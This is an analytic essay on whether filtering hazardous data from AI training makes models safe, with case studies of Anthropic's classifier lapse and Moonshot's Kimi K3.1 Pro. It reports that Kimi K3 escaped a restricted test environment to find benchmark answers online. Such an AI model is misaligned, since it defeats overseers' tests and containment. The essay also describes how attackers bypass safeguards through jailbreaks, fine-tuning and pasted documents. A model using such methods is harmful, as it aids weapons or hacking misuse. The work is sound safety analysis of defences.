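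Comparing a filtered model with reference books is no longer enough to measure uplift if the model would have web access and several days to work. Every group in the experiment should have a search engine, and the models should be allowed to work as agents on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one.

| Result with search allowed | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| People with the filtered model do no better than people with search alone | The model adds little to the hazard |
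| The filtered model helps, but its unfiltered twin helps more | Filtering removes part of the uplift |
| Both models help equally | Filtering adds no protection on this task |

A developer that reports only closed-book scores has not shown which row its model belongs in. The correct row could also change after release, because better search tools or agent software can improve a model without changing its weights.

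### Which hazards filtering still obstructs

Filtering protects least when the missing knowledge is public, clearly written and easy to search for. A standard laboratory method or a well-documented software flaw can usually be found with a few searches, and the open-book test suggests that a filtered model will use it about as readily as an unfiltered version of the same model. Some protection remains if the attacker has no internet connection or fears leaving a record with the search engine company, but an attacker can get around both obstacles by downloading the papers in advance.

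Filtering should be a greater obstacle when the knowledge is hard to find. An unfiltered model may have absorbed hints from hundreds of old reports, foreign-language articles and forum posts, and can combine them without having to look for them. A filtered model has to find each hint, and its training data may contain neither the right search term nor any sign that the hint exists. A search for "burnt-crust pudding" helps only someone who has heard that the pudding has a burnt crust. The high estimated cost of collecting good documents for a fine-tuning attack is consistent with this, but none of these studies compared easily found hazards with obscure ones, so the ranking is an inference.

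Filtering probably works best for scarce knowledge, such as an unpublished result that briefly appeared online. A model trained on the page may retain the result after its owner takes the page down. If the developer removed the page before training, a later search may find nothing, and the model is unlikely to deduce a measurement that only one laboratory has made.

Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people acquire by doing a task and seldom write down. It is often the hardest part for an attacker to get, but filtering adds only a little to the difficulty because there is little text to remove. A filter can remove the fragments that reach the web, such as a technician's notes on why a procedure keeps failing, from the training data. A search engine may still find those notes, and an agent that can read a photograph of the failed experiment might suggest the cause without them.

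By this reasoning, filtering is least promising against hacking, because much of the knowledge is public, an agent can do most of the work, and general programming skill makes up for much of what a filter removes. Filtering is more promising against biological hazards that depend on obscure measurements, but this advantage will shrink as agents get better at finding obscure documents. Developers should therefore repeat their tests with the best search tools an attacker could attach to the model.

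## Combining filtering with other safeguards

An attacker can get past a filter by fine-tuning the model on the missing material or by putting that material in the prompt. Defenders of filtering accept this, but argue that other safeguards will stop many of the people the filter doesn't. This is defense in depth, which *Deep Ignorance* describes as a ubiquitous principle in safety engineering. It is also called the Swiss cheese model, for which the paper cites James Reason (1990). Each safeguard has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up.

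An extra safeguard therefore adds little protection if it fails in the same cases as the others. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats several safeguards at once. For example, a hospital with two backup generators in the same basement can lose both in one flood.

One omission can defeat several safeguards on a language model if they all rely on the same information. Suppose a developer wants to keep the recipe for Tarnwick pudding secret and uses one list of terms to filter the training data, write examples for refusal training and scan users' questions. If the list omits an old regional name for the pudding, the model learns the recipes that use that name. It may also have no training to refuse a question that uses the name, and the scanner lets the question through.

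### The arithmetic of two layers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model. The filter fails in 20% of them, because the attacker already has the missing knowledge or can supply it. The model's other safeguards, taken together, fail in 10%. An attempt succeeds only if both fail.

Suppose a filter stops 80% of attempts to misuse a model and the other safeguards stop 90%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the other safeguards. If the failures are independent, the filter stops 80 of those and 20 succeed, so the overall failure rate is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. But if whoever can defeat the other safeguards can also defeat the filter, all 100 succeed and the failure rate is 10%, the same as without the filter.

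The chance that the filter and the other safeguards both fail is the chance that the other safeguards fail, multiplied by the chance that the filter fails against someone who has already beaten them. That second chance is 20% in the independent case and 100% in the bad one, although the filter's failure rate over all 1,000 attempts is 20% in both. A developer that reports only the overall rate has therefore not shown what its filter adds to the other safeguards.

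Real attackers probably fall somewhere between these cases, because some are more skilled than others. The next table keeps the same overall rates but divides the attempts between two groups. Within each group, the failures are independent.

| Attackers | Attempts | Filter fails | Other safeguards fail | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) | 48 |
| Unskilled | 800 | 80 (10%) | 20 (2.5%) | 2 |
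| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) | 50 |

The overall failure rate is now 5%, two and a half times the 2% a developer would get by multiplying 20% by 10%, because skill helps an attacker get past both layers. The filter still halves the number of successes, from 100 to 50, but almost all of the remaining 50 come from the skilled group.

Something similar may well happen with biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed its input and output classifiers to meet a standard aimed mainly at chemical and biological threats from people with relatively modest resources and expertise. Filtering the training data should also hinder these people most. An expert with a good library may find both layers easier to defeat, so combining them would protect less against experts than the separate test results suggest.

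To estimate how often filtering fails once the other safeguards have failed, a developer could collect jailbreaks that beat those safeguards and check whether the answers they produce are useful. It would run the same jailbreaks on the filtered model and on an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Testers should be allowed to supply their own documents, because someone who has prepared a jailbreak may have prepared documents too.

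### Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model

*Deep Ignorance* tested circuit breaking on models already trained on filtered data. The researchers added small sets of extra weights at six points in the network. They trained these weights to leave the model's internal signals unchanged when it reads harmless text, and to turn the signals in an unrelated direction when it reads hazardous text, so that later parts of the network can't use them. In a second version, they also disturbed the signals during training to push the model towards unwanted answers, and trained it to resist.

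Filtering and circuit breaking had different weaknesses when tested separately. The circuit-broken models were better than the filtered ones at resisting few-shot attacks, which put 16 solved questions in the prompt. The filtered models did better on average against attacks in which a program adjusts a string of nonsense characters until it draws out correct answers.

Latent-space attacks alter the model's internal signals. The second version of circuit breaking resisted them better than filtering did on multiple-choice questions, but filtering did better on the cloze test.

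Models with both safeguards were more resistant to few-shot and latent-space attacks, and did about as well as before on the other tests. They also resisted using supplied text. Having both safeguards helped at most slightly against fine-tuning alone, and no defense tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

The gains fit the condition for defense in depth, since circuit breaking helped most where the filter was weak. But the attacks were attempts to raise a score on biology questions, so they do not measure how likely a real attacker who beats one safeguard is to beat the other. The results may also differ for much larger models.

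Safeguards can also interfere with each other. *Deep Ignorance* suggests giving trusted researchers a database of restricted material. This requires a model that can use text it wasn't trained on, which circuit breaking is meant to prevent. A developer that wanted both would probably have to run one version of the model for the public and another, without circuit breaking, for the trusted researchers.

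Most developers who talk of several layers mean a different combination, which adds filtering to refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring. The study offers little evidence about that combination. Its models answered only single test questions, and they had not had the usual fine-tuning to follow instructions, so the study could not test how filtering works together with refusals.

Filtering and refusal training may interact badly, so it is worth testing them together. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that trained models on data with toxic and other harmful text filtered out and then gave them safety training. Certain prompts sometimes manipulated these models more easily than models trained on unfiltered data and given the same safety training.

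Both teams suspected that a model may need to understand harm to resist it, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues doubt that this applies to precise scientific facts. If they are right, filtering out virology should leave a model's refusals about as strong as they would be without the filter. Their distinction is a guess about why different experiments disagreed. A developer can test it by giving a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one the same refusal training, then trying the same jailbreaks on both.

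### The objection that filtering is redundant

A critic may reply that adding the filter to other safeguards is pointless, because it is unnecessary if they work and not enough to prevent harm if they fail.

A filter can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attempt. In the example with independent failures, the other safeguards worked 90% of the time and still let 100 attempts through. The filter stopped 80 of those and missed 20. The critic treats a safeguard as something that either works or doesn't. That objection is right only when the people who defeat the other safeguards nearly always defeat the filter too, which depends on how they got past the others.

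Data filtering can help against jailbreaks. Refusal training, classifiers and human review all depend on recognizing that a request is dangerous, so one good disguise may defeat all of them. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors who want to misuse its models know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Filtering doesn't depend on how a request is worded, because it removes hazardous information before training. A disguised request for a dangerous recipe may get past the classifiers and refusals, but the model can then give only a bad guess at the recipe.

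An attacker can paste the information that was filtered out of the training data into the prompt, but this gives the classifiers more to detect. A short, disguised question can look innocent, while a paper on growing a pathogen is easier to recognise. On a hosted model, filtering may therefore push attackers towards a method that the classifiers are more likely to catch. If so, the two safeguards together would stop more attacks than they would if their failures were independent. The advantage is probably modest, because honest biologists paste in similar papers every day and the developer can't block them all.

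Filtering also holds up better than refusals against repeated attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a jailbreak works on one try in ten and that each try is independent. Someone who tries 50 times has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once. But an attacker who doesn't have the right documents at the first try usually won't have them at the fiftieth. If only 20% of attackers have them, the other 80% can get past every refusal and still learn little. Developers can limit the number of tries by closing accounts, as long as they notice the attempts.

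### Eleven months without classifiers

Safeguards can also fail because somebody switches them off by mistake. One such lapse came to light through Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to test models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

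The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged exchanges never reached reviewers. A single setting could therefore disable two measures that a developer could easily count as separate safeguards, since blocking stops a dangerous answer and logging lets staff find out who asked for it.

Vetting the contractors might have added another layer of protection, but Anthropic left it to outside vendors, many of which had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than just choose between prepared answers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, such as a red-teaming position, which involves looking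 for ways around a model's safeguards.

Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people on these platforms had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and red-teaming had produced another 378. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that staff then read the remaining 62, along with a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both harmless and harmful purposes.

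This is only partly reassuring, because a model that searches old transcripts for dangerous content may miss a well-disguised request for the same reason a classifier would have missed it at the time. The review also can't show what would have happened if a determined attacker had known about the gap.

A second lapse in April 2026 involved control over who could use a model. Contractors at a data-labelling firm exploited a flaw to get a key to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, and used it outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including two weeks when they could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of being warned, but the warning came from outside the company.

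Clubic reports that Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about. The company raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

The critic assumes that a developer knows whether its other safeguards are working. Anthropic discovered only after its previous risk report, in February 2026, that the classifiers had been off for about nine months. A filter is useful in this situation because no setting on the developer's servers can put the missing knowledge back into the model. The model's refusals would also have stayed in place, although red-teamers had the job of getting round them.

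How much a filter would have added depends on whether the contractor had relevant documents. Without them, the contractor would have been stuck, just as someone who had jailbroken a filtered model would be. A contractor who pasted in a collection of papers would have had an easier time than usual, because the classifier that might have recognised them was off. Jerry Wei's account suggests that Anthropic did not rely on filtering against these weapons, so the case is evidence that other safeguards lapse, but not of how well a filter would have made up for the lapse.

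Filtering can also fail if a fault in the pipeline lets a batch of documents into the training data unchecked. The error might go unnoticed until the finished model answers a question it should have been unable to answer. Correcting it would take the developer longer than turning a classifier back on.

### Stolen and published weights

Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model escapes its classifiers and account monitoring and can train away its refusals, but the effects of filtering its training data remain in the stolen copy. Those effects may do little to hinder a group able to break into a leading AI company, since such a group can probably also find people who know what the filter removed, or pay someone to collect the documents.

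Filtering could add more protection if the thief passes the weights on. A copy that leaks to the public will reach many people who could never have stolen it, and most of them will have neither the documents nor the skill to restore the missing knowledge. This protection lasts until someone restores the knowledge and shares the restored model.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same advantages as someone who steals a closed model's weights, without needing the skill to steal them. The downloaded model includes circuit breaking and refusals, but fine-tuning can soon undo both, which leaves pretraining filtering as the most durable safeguard inside the model.

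The invented numbers illustrate how this affects the defenders' reply. With the model on the developer's servers and independent failures, the other safeguards stopped 900 of the 1,000 attempts, the filter stopped 80 more, and 20 succeeded. If publishing the weights makes the other safeguards fail every time, all 1,000 attempts reach the filter. It stops 800 instead of 80, which makes it far more valuable, but the model is much less safe because 200 attempts succeed instead of 20.

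Even 200 is optimistic if the filter's 20% failure rate came from tests on a hosted model, because people with their own copy of the model can fine-tune it as well as supply it with documents.

Multiplying failure rates also stops making sense when someone has a private copy of the model. It suits attempts that must get past every safeguard at once, as a request to a hosted model must. A person with the weights can work on the safeguards one at a time and keep the result of each success. The total effort is then roughly the sum of the effort each safeguard takes to overcome, so one that is easy to remove adds little to the total, however many others there are.

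Some safeguards outside the model still work after its weights are published. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can add its own classifiers, although an attacker can avoid these by downloading the model. A laboratory supplier that checks its customers can refuse an order no matter which model helped write it. *Deep Ignorance* accepts that managing the risk of open-weight models may take monitoring and other measures beyond the model, because the risk depends partly on the resources and goals of people the developer doesn't know.

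Defense in depth is therefore a better argument for filtering hosted models than open-weight ones, even though developers need the filter most for open-weight models. A developer that publishes its weights can call the filter one layer among several only if it can name other layers that still work on a downloaded copy. Classifiers on its own website don't count, and neither do refusals unless it has tested how much fine-tuning they survive. If the developer relies heavily on outside controls, such as suppliers' checks, it should say who runs them and what evidence there is that they would stop an attacker who already has the model's help.

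## Deciding whether other safeguards can be relaxed

A developer that filters its training data well has a reason to reconsider its other safeguards, because they all have drawbacks. Classifiers that detect biological weapons content also block some biologists doing legitimate work. Refusal training can make a model refuse harmless questions, and account monitoring needs staff. If filtering has made the model much less dangerous, the developer may be able to loosen one of these safeguards and still have a safer product than it had before filtering.

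Relaxing other safeguards because the training data was filtered is justified if the developer has measured how much protection the filter adds and gives up less than that, but complacent if the developer only assumes that the filter works. Outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened, since the developer announces a filtered model with fewer restrictions either way.

Filtering training data can replace another safeguard only against attacks that the filtering stops. Suppose the developer that deleted Tarnwick pudding from its training data also scans questions and uploaded files for the word "Tarnwick", and the scanner keeps blocking people who want the village's bus timetable. If tests show that the model can't produce the recipe, even with hints, the developer can stop scanning short questions and lose very little protection. It should keep scanning uploaded files, because the model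 could still get the recipe from a cookbook that a user uploads.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm where its developer means to use it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the arguments AI developers can make into four kinds: that the system is unable to cause the harm, that control measures would prevent it, that the system would behave well even though it could cause harm, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

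The claim that a filtered model is safe because it lacks hazardous knowledge is an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues require such an argument to hold in any realistic setting, without help from control measures. If it succeeds, the developer doesn't need refusals or classifiers for that hazard, which makes it the strongest ground for relaxing them.

An inability argument is also hard to make for a filtered model. Besides scoring low on closed-book tests, the model would have to fail when a user gives it the relevant papers and when it works as an agent with a search engine. If the weights are public, it would have to fail after fine-tuning too. No safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text, so an inability argument for those models would not hold against an attacker who has the weights and the papers. A narrower claim about attackers who have no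 suitable papers could hold.

The developer also has to show how its test results relate to the harm. One way is to list the steps of a harmful project and find an essential one that attackers can't manage alone and the model can't help them with. Testers have to try at least as hard as a real attacker would, or the model may fail only because they used it badly. The developer should leave a margin, because a model that narrowly fails a test today may pass it with slightly better software.

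Inability arguments stop holding over time, and Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on them less as AI systems become more capable. With a filtered model, the argument can stop holding even if the developer changes nothing, because someone else may put the missing recipe on a popular website, publish a copy of the model with the knowledge restored, or write agent software that is better at finding obscure documents.

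### Seat belts and careless drivers

The idea that protection makes people careless is older than AI. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the seat belts and other safety devices that US law had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, because drivers who felt safer took more risks, which offset the benefit almost completely. His data over time suggested that the devices had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents, though his comparison between places did not show this pattern.

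Later research disputes how large the effect is. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) used differences in when US states introduced these laws to study their effects. It found that the laws reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that people who wore seat belts drove more dangerously. Risk compensation could therefore cancel a protection, reduce it a little, or make no measurable difference.

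A developer has some reasons to compensate more than a driver. A driver who takes a corner too fast may be hurt, while the victims of a misused model would mostly be strangers to the company, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's figures. The company also earns money from a model that refuses less. But drivers can speed up without thinking, whereas a company has to decide to switch off a classifier, and its staff may object. Research on roads doesn't show how these pressures balance, so it is a reason to check whether AI companies relax other safeguards, but it can't be used to estimate by how much.

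### How much protection a filter can replace

In the earlier example of two layers, the developer's existing safeguards fail in 10% of attempts, and it believes its new filter fails in 20%. If the failures are independent, adding the filter cuts the overall failure rate from 10% to 2%.

The developer could now relax its other safeguards until they fail in 50% of attempts, because 20% of 50% is 10%, the same risk as before it filtered the training data. Up to this break-even point, the public is at least as safe as it was, and the developer's customers have a less restrictive model.

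But suppose the filter really fails in 80% of attempts. If the other safeguards fail in 50%, the overall failure rate is 40%, four times the original risk. These numbers are invented, and the next table shows how the result depends on the filter and on how far the developer relaxes the other safeguards.

| True failure rate of the filter | Other safeguards still fail in 10% | Weakened to 20% | Weakened to 50% |
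|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 80% | 8% | 16% | 40% |

If the developer leaves its other safeguards alone, even the bad filter lowers the overall failure rate slightly, to 8%. The harm comes from relaxing those safeguards because of a wrong estimate of the filter's failure rate. A developer that relaxes them all the way to its supposed break-even point multiplies its original risk by the filter's true failure rate divided by the rate it believed. Here that is 80 divided by 20, so the risk quadruples. The multiple is the same however good the other safeguards were originally.

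A fourfold error is quite possible. For example, a developer might test its filter only with closed-book questions and find that it nearly always works, while most real attackers give the model documents to work from. Attackers who get past the other safeguards may also be better than average at getting past the filter, which would lower the break-even point further.

A developer that is unsure how well its filter works should allow for the bad case. If it considers failure rates of 20% and 80% equally likely, the average is 50%, and it can let the failure rate of the other safeguards rise only to 20% before the expected gain is gone. It should also consider whether it could reverse the decision. A company that hosts its model can turn a classifier back on if it learns that the filter is worse than it thought, but no company can retrain the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

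### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in late October 2026, is a useful case because the company published results with and without the removal of hacking data. The newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), which acknowledges some help from AI, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the data for mid-training, the stage after the main pretraining, and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept general coding tasks.

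Removing hacking data only from K3.1 Pro's later training is a weaker measure than filtering from the start. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on an earlier model, Kimi K3, so anything K3 learned about hacking in pretraining could remain in the weights. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works much less well when it starts late, so the removal would probably have a limited effect.

Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, in which an agent gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The agent has three attempts to make the program run code that the agent has chosen. The targets include the Linux kernel.

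| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

These figures all come from Moonshot, and The Indian Express noted when the company announced the model that nobody had independently verified the results. If the figures are right, the removal reduced the number of tasks solved by about a tenth and doubled the share left unsolved, from 9.5% to 19%.

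Removing security material from K3.1 Pro's training data reduced its gain over K3 from 57.2 points to 47.7, or by about a sixth. Some of that material may have escaped removal, but general coding skill probably accounts for much of the remaining gain.

The limit of three attempts is also arbitrary. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would solve about 89% of the tasks with a fourth attempt and 94% with a fifth, so one or two extra attempts would roughly make up for the missing data. Some tasks are probably beyond the model however often it tries, in which case it would need more extra attempts than that. But a hacker with a private copy can still make many more than five attempts.

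According to Maier, Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, that open models help defenders inspect old software, and that capability should spread gradually. Moonshot did not claim that the model is unable to hack. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

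That argument rests on a comparison with closed models, so it permits more dangerous releases every time those models improve. It also leaves out the classifiers and account monitoring around closed models, which a private copy of K3.1 Pro lacks. A downloadable model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than a closed model that scores higher.

### The release of the weights and the outside tests

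Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported. The licence lets people modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. Metro Libre describes two conditions, both commercial. Companies that earn more than $20 million a year by selling access to the model need an agreement with Moonshot, and very large products have to display its name.

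The model's size may do more than the licence to discourage casual tampering. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The full files are about 5.6 terabytes, and even a heavily compressed version needs about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold.

Renting the equipment is still affordable for an organised group. Repeating the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning attack would take about 15 times as much computation, because 104 billion is about 15 times the size of that study's models. At the same prices, this would cost very roughly $750 to $2,600, although the attacker would need about 40 H200 processors just to hold the full files. Restoring hacking skill may take practice exercises as well as documents, and the exercises could cost more. An attacker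 might not bother, because DeepSeek's model is also open and scored higher on Moonshot's test.

Outside results began to appear within days, but none measures what the removal achieved. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall in Agent Arena, which draws on more than 17,500 sessions of people using models for long tasks. This supports Moonshot's claim that the model is good at general work. To check the 9.5-point gap, outsiders would need the version trained without the removal, which Moonshot has an obvious reason not to publish.

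They can at least test the released model on public benchmarks such as ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. IT之家 reproduces scores of 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, 83% for Claude Fable 5.1, 91% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important benchmark, despite the missing data.

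K3 had done much worse on ExploitBench three months earlier. When the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it jointly in July, it scored 32% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading US models averaged about 76% (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which gives the attacker control of the target, while the best US models managed it on 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten tries.

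By October, K3.1 Pro's reported hacking score was close to the July average of the leading US models, although someone could have used the earlier results to argue that Moonshot's models were too weak at hacking to worry about. The earlier score and K3.1 Pro's come from different testers, who may have used different settings, but settings alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The Decoder suggests that K3's low score may come from its training data. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little about advanced hacking. If the accusation is true, K3 was partly ignorant by accident, and the next model did not share that ignorance.

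### Whether Moonshot relaxed anything

This would be a case of risk compensation only if Moonshot had weakened an existing safeguard or left out one it would otherwise have added. There is little sign that it weakened anything. UK AISI / CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive hacking. Moonshot therefore had few working restrictions on hacking to relax when it began to remove the data.

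K3.1 Pro's refusals may be stronger than K3's. In tests that the research organisation FAR.AI published on 9 November, the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). The two results make it harder to argue that Moonshot abandoned its refusal training, but they do not prove that the company improved it, because the government evaluators gave K3 hacking tasks to carry out rather than asking it for help with an attack.

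The refusals are easy to bypass. By adding a short piece of text, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine got harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. Against someone who knows this, refusals add almost no protection, so nearly all the protection inside the model has to come from the missing data. With that protection, the model can still solve 81% of the hacking tasks on Moonshot's test. The removal Moonshot reported did not cover chemical or biological weapons, so it offers no protection there.

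Publishing the weights could count as relaxing safeguards, because it gives up classifiers and account monitoring on private copies. Moonshot had already published K3's weights, so removing data did not start the practice, but it may have affected the release of K3.1 Pro. That model scores lower than DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's test, and would have scored higher without the removal. Moonshot might have withheld or delayed the stronger version. If so, the filter replaced a much more effective safeguard, which was not publishing the model. The company's stated rule makes this plausible, but only its records could confirm it.

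Moonshot may also have had a reason unrelated to its other safeguards. The Indian Express reports that, in the week before the announcement, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. A company that expects such rules might remove hacking data so that it would still be allowed to publish.

O'Brien had Moonshot in mind when he worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. One reader, who had seen little about filtering from the developers of open models, asked him which companies were doing this. Another thought the concern was misplaced, arguing that companies that advertise filtering usually publish a poor model under the name of a good one. O'Brien answered that K3.1 Pro was too capable to dismiss, that its results after filtering looked weak, and that news headlines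 had mentioned the curbs but not how weak they were. The second reader then predicted that the published weights would be worse than the model Moonshot had been demonstrating. The Agent Arena ranking is slight evidence against that prediction, but it may reflect the version on Moonshot's own servers.

O'Brien's example supports the claim about false assurance better than the claim about relaxed safeguards. Someone who read only that Moonshot had curbed its model's hacking ability would not guess that the model was more than twice as good at hacking as its predecessor. O'Brien mainly criticized developers for having barely begun to invest in more durable safeguards. Failing to build a safeguard can be as dangerous as removing one, but it is risk compensation only if the developer would have built the safeguard if there had been no filter.

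### Other developers that filter

Several Chinese companies faced the same decision in autumn 2026 and chose differently. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Alibaba announced its latest flagship model without publishing the weights, which protects against far more kinds of tampering than Tencent's approach does. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

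These precautions address a real threat. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson also show that a developer can reduce a model's abilities and keep other safeguards, since Alibaba's recent models had weaker attacking skills and Alibaba did not publish their weights.

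OpenAI's gpt-oss models are the clearest example of filtering combined with other safeguards. According to their August 2025 model card, OpenAI removed hazardous biological material from the pretraining data, using filters it had built for an earlier model. It also trained the models to refuse harmful requests and warned that businesses using them might need to add their own protections.

OpenAI based its case on testing rather than on the filter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main test. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as they could make it at biological and hacking tasks, and let it browse the web for the biological ones. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields.

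OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss was an inability argument that accounted for an attacker. It would have held even if the filter had done nothing. This mattered because Casper and colleagues later listed gpt-oss as a case where filtering failed. A developer that had relaxed its refusal training because of that filter would have lost protection and gained little. OpenAI didn't disclose the length of its attack, however. It also compared the model with the systems of 2025, so the result doesn't show what people could do with the same weights and the agent software of late 2026.

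Some developers have relied almost entirely on filtering. Scale AI, which took part in the study of Evo 2 by Wei and colleagues, says that developers of biological models depend on removing data about dangerous pathogens to prevent misuse. A model that predicts genetic sequences does not hold conversations, so it can't learn to decline requests as a chatbot does. The filter may have been the only safeguard available inside such a model, and its developers had no refusal training to relax. Relying on the filter is still risky, because filtered protein models can easily regain the capabilities that filtering removed.

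Official praise for filtering could encourage more developers to rely on it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* repeats the finding from *Deep Ignorance* that filtering had a tenfold advantage over defences added later. A developer could mistake this comparison between methods for a measure of how much protection filtering gives.

No study appears to have measured whether developers weaken their other safeguards after they begin filtering training data. The K3.1 Pro case doesn't clearly show such weakening, and the gpt-oss case suggests the opposite, but two cases chosen because they were well publicised can't establish what is typical.

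To check whether filtering leads a developer to relax its other safeguards, researchers could compare its successive models. They would put the same questions and jailbreaks to each model and measure how often it refuses requests on the filtered subject and on other hazards. If refusals on hacking weakened after a company removed hacking data, while refusals on chemical weapons stayed the same, the filter would be a likely cause. Running FAR.AI's tests on K3 as well as K3.1 Pro would be a start. Researchers would also need to know which classifiers the company runs on its own servers and when it changed them, which companies seldom publish.

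### What a developer's claim should state

A customer or regulator can judge a claim that filtering has made a model safe only if the claim is specific. The developer should state the six things in the table below. The last column compares them with Moonshot's claim, as described by Constantin Maier in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) and by The Indian Express.

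| What to state | What it lets a reader check | Kimi K3.1 Pro, as these accounts describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic removed, and from which stages of training | Which hazards the filter doesn't cover | Security data, from mid-training and reinforcement learning |
| Tests, with scores for an unfiltered twin | How much the filter changed | 81.0% against 90.5% on a private test |
| Attack budget | What it costs to restore the knowledge | No fine-tuning attack mentioned |
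| Tools and documents allowed | Whether the result holds for an agent with sources | Source code and a hint |
| Remaining safeguards | What still works if the filter fails | Little detail |
| Retest date | When the claim expires | None mentioned |

Moonshot's testing was better than most developers', since few publish a comparison with an unfiltered version. The missing attack budget is less serious here than it would be for a model that had scored near zero, because the released model already solves 81% of the tasks and an attacker has little capability to restore.

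The developer should state precisely what it filtered. "Cyber data" could mean only working attack programs, or it could also include textbooks on how computers manage memory, and removing the textbooks too would produce a very different model. The developer should also name related hazards that it did not filter, so that nobody assumes a model trained without hacking data will handle questions about nerve agents safely.

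The attack budget should include the number of training steps, the amount and source of the data, the amount of computing used, and the skill of the people who ran the attack. Evaluators should also report how much of the missing ability the attack restored.

The developer should say exactly what a model could use during each test and check what it did use. Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped from a restricted test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. A filtered model that did this would appear to know things it had only looked up.

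The developer should list the remaining safeguards that work on its own servers separately from those that still work on a downloaded copy, and give the failure rate of each against someone who has already beaten the filter. If it has loosened any of these safeguards since the previous model, it should say so and show its break-even calculation, using both its best estimate of the filter's failure rate and the worst plausible rate.

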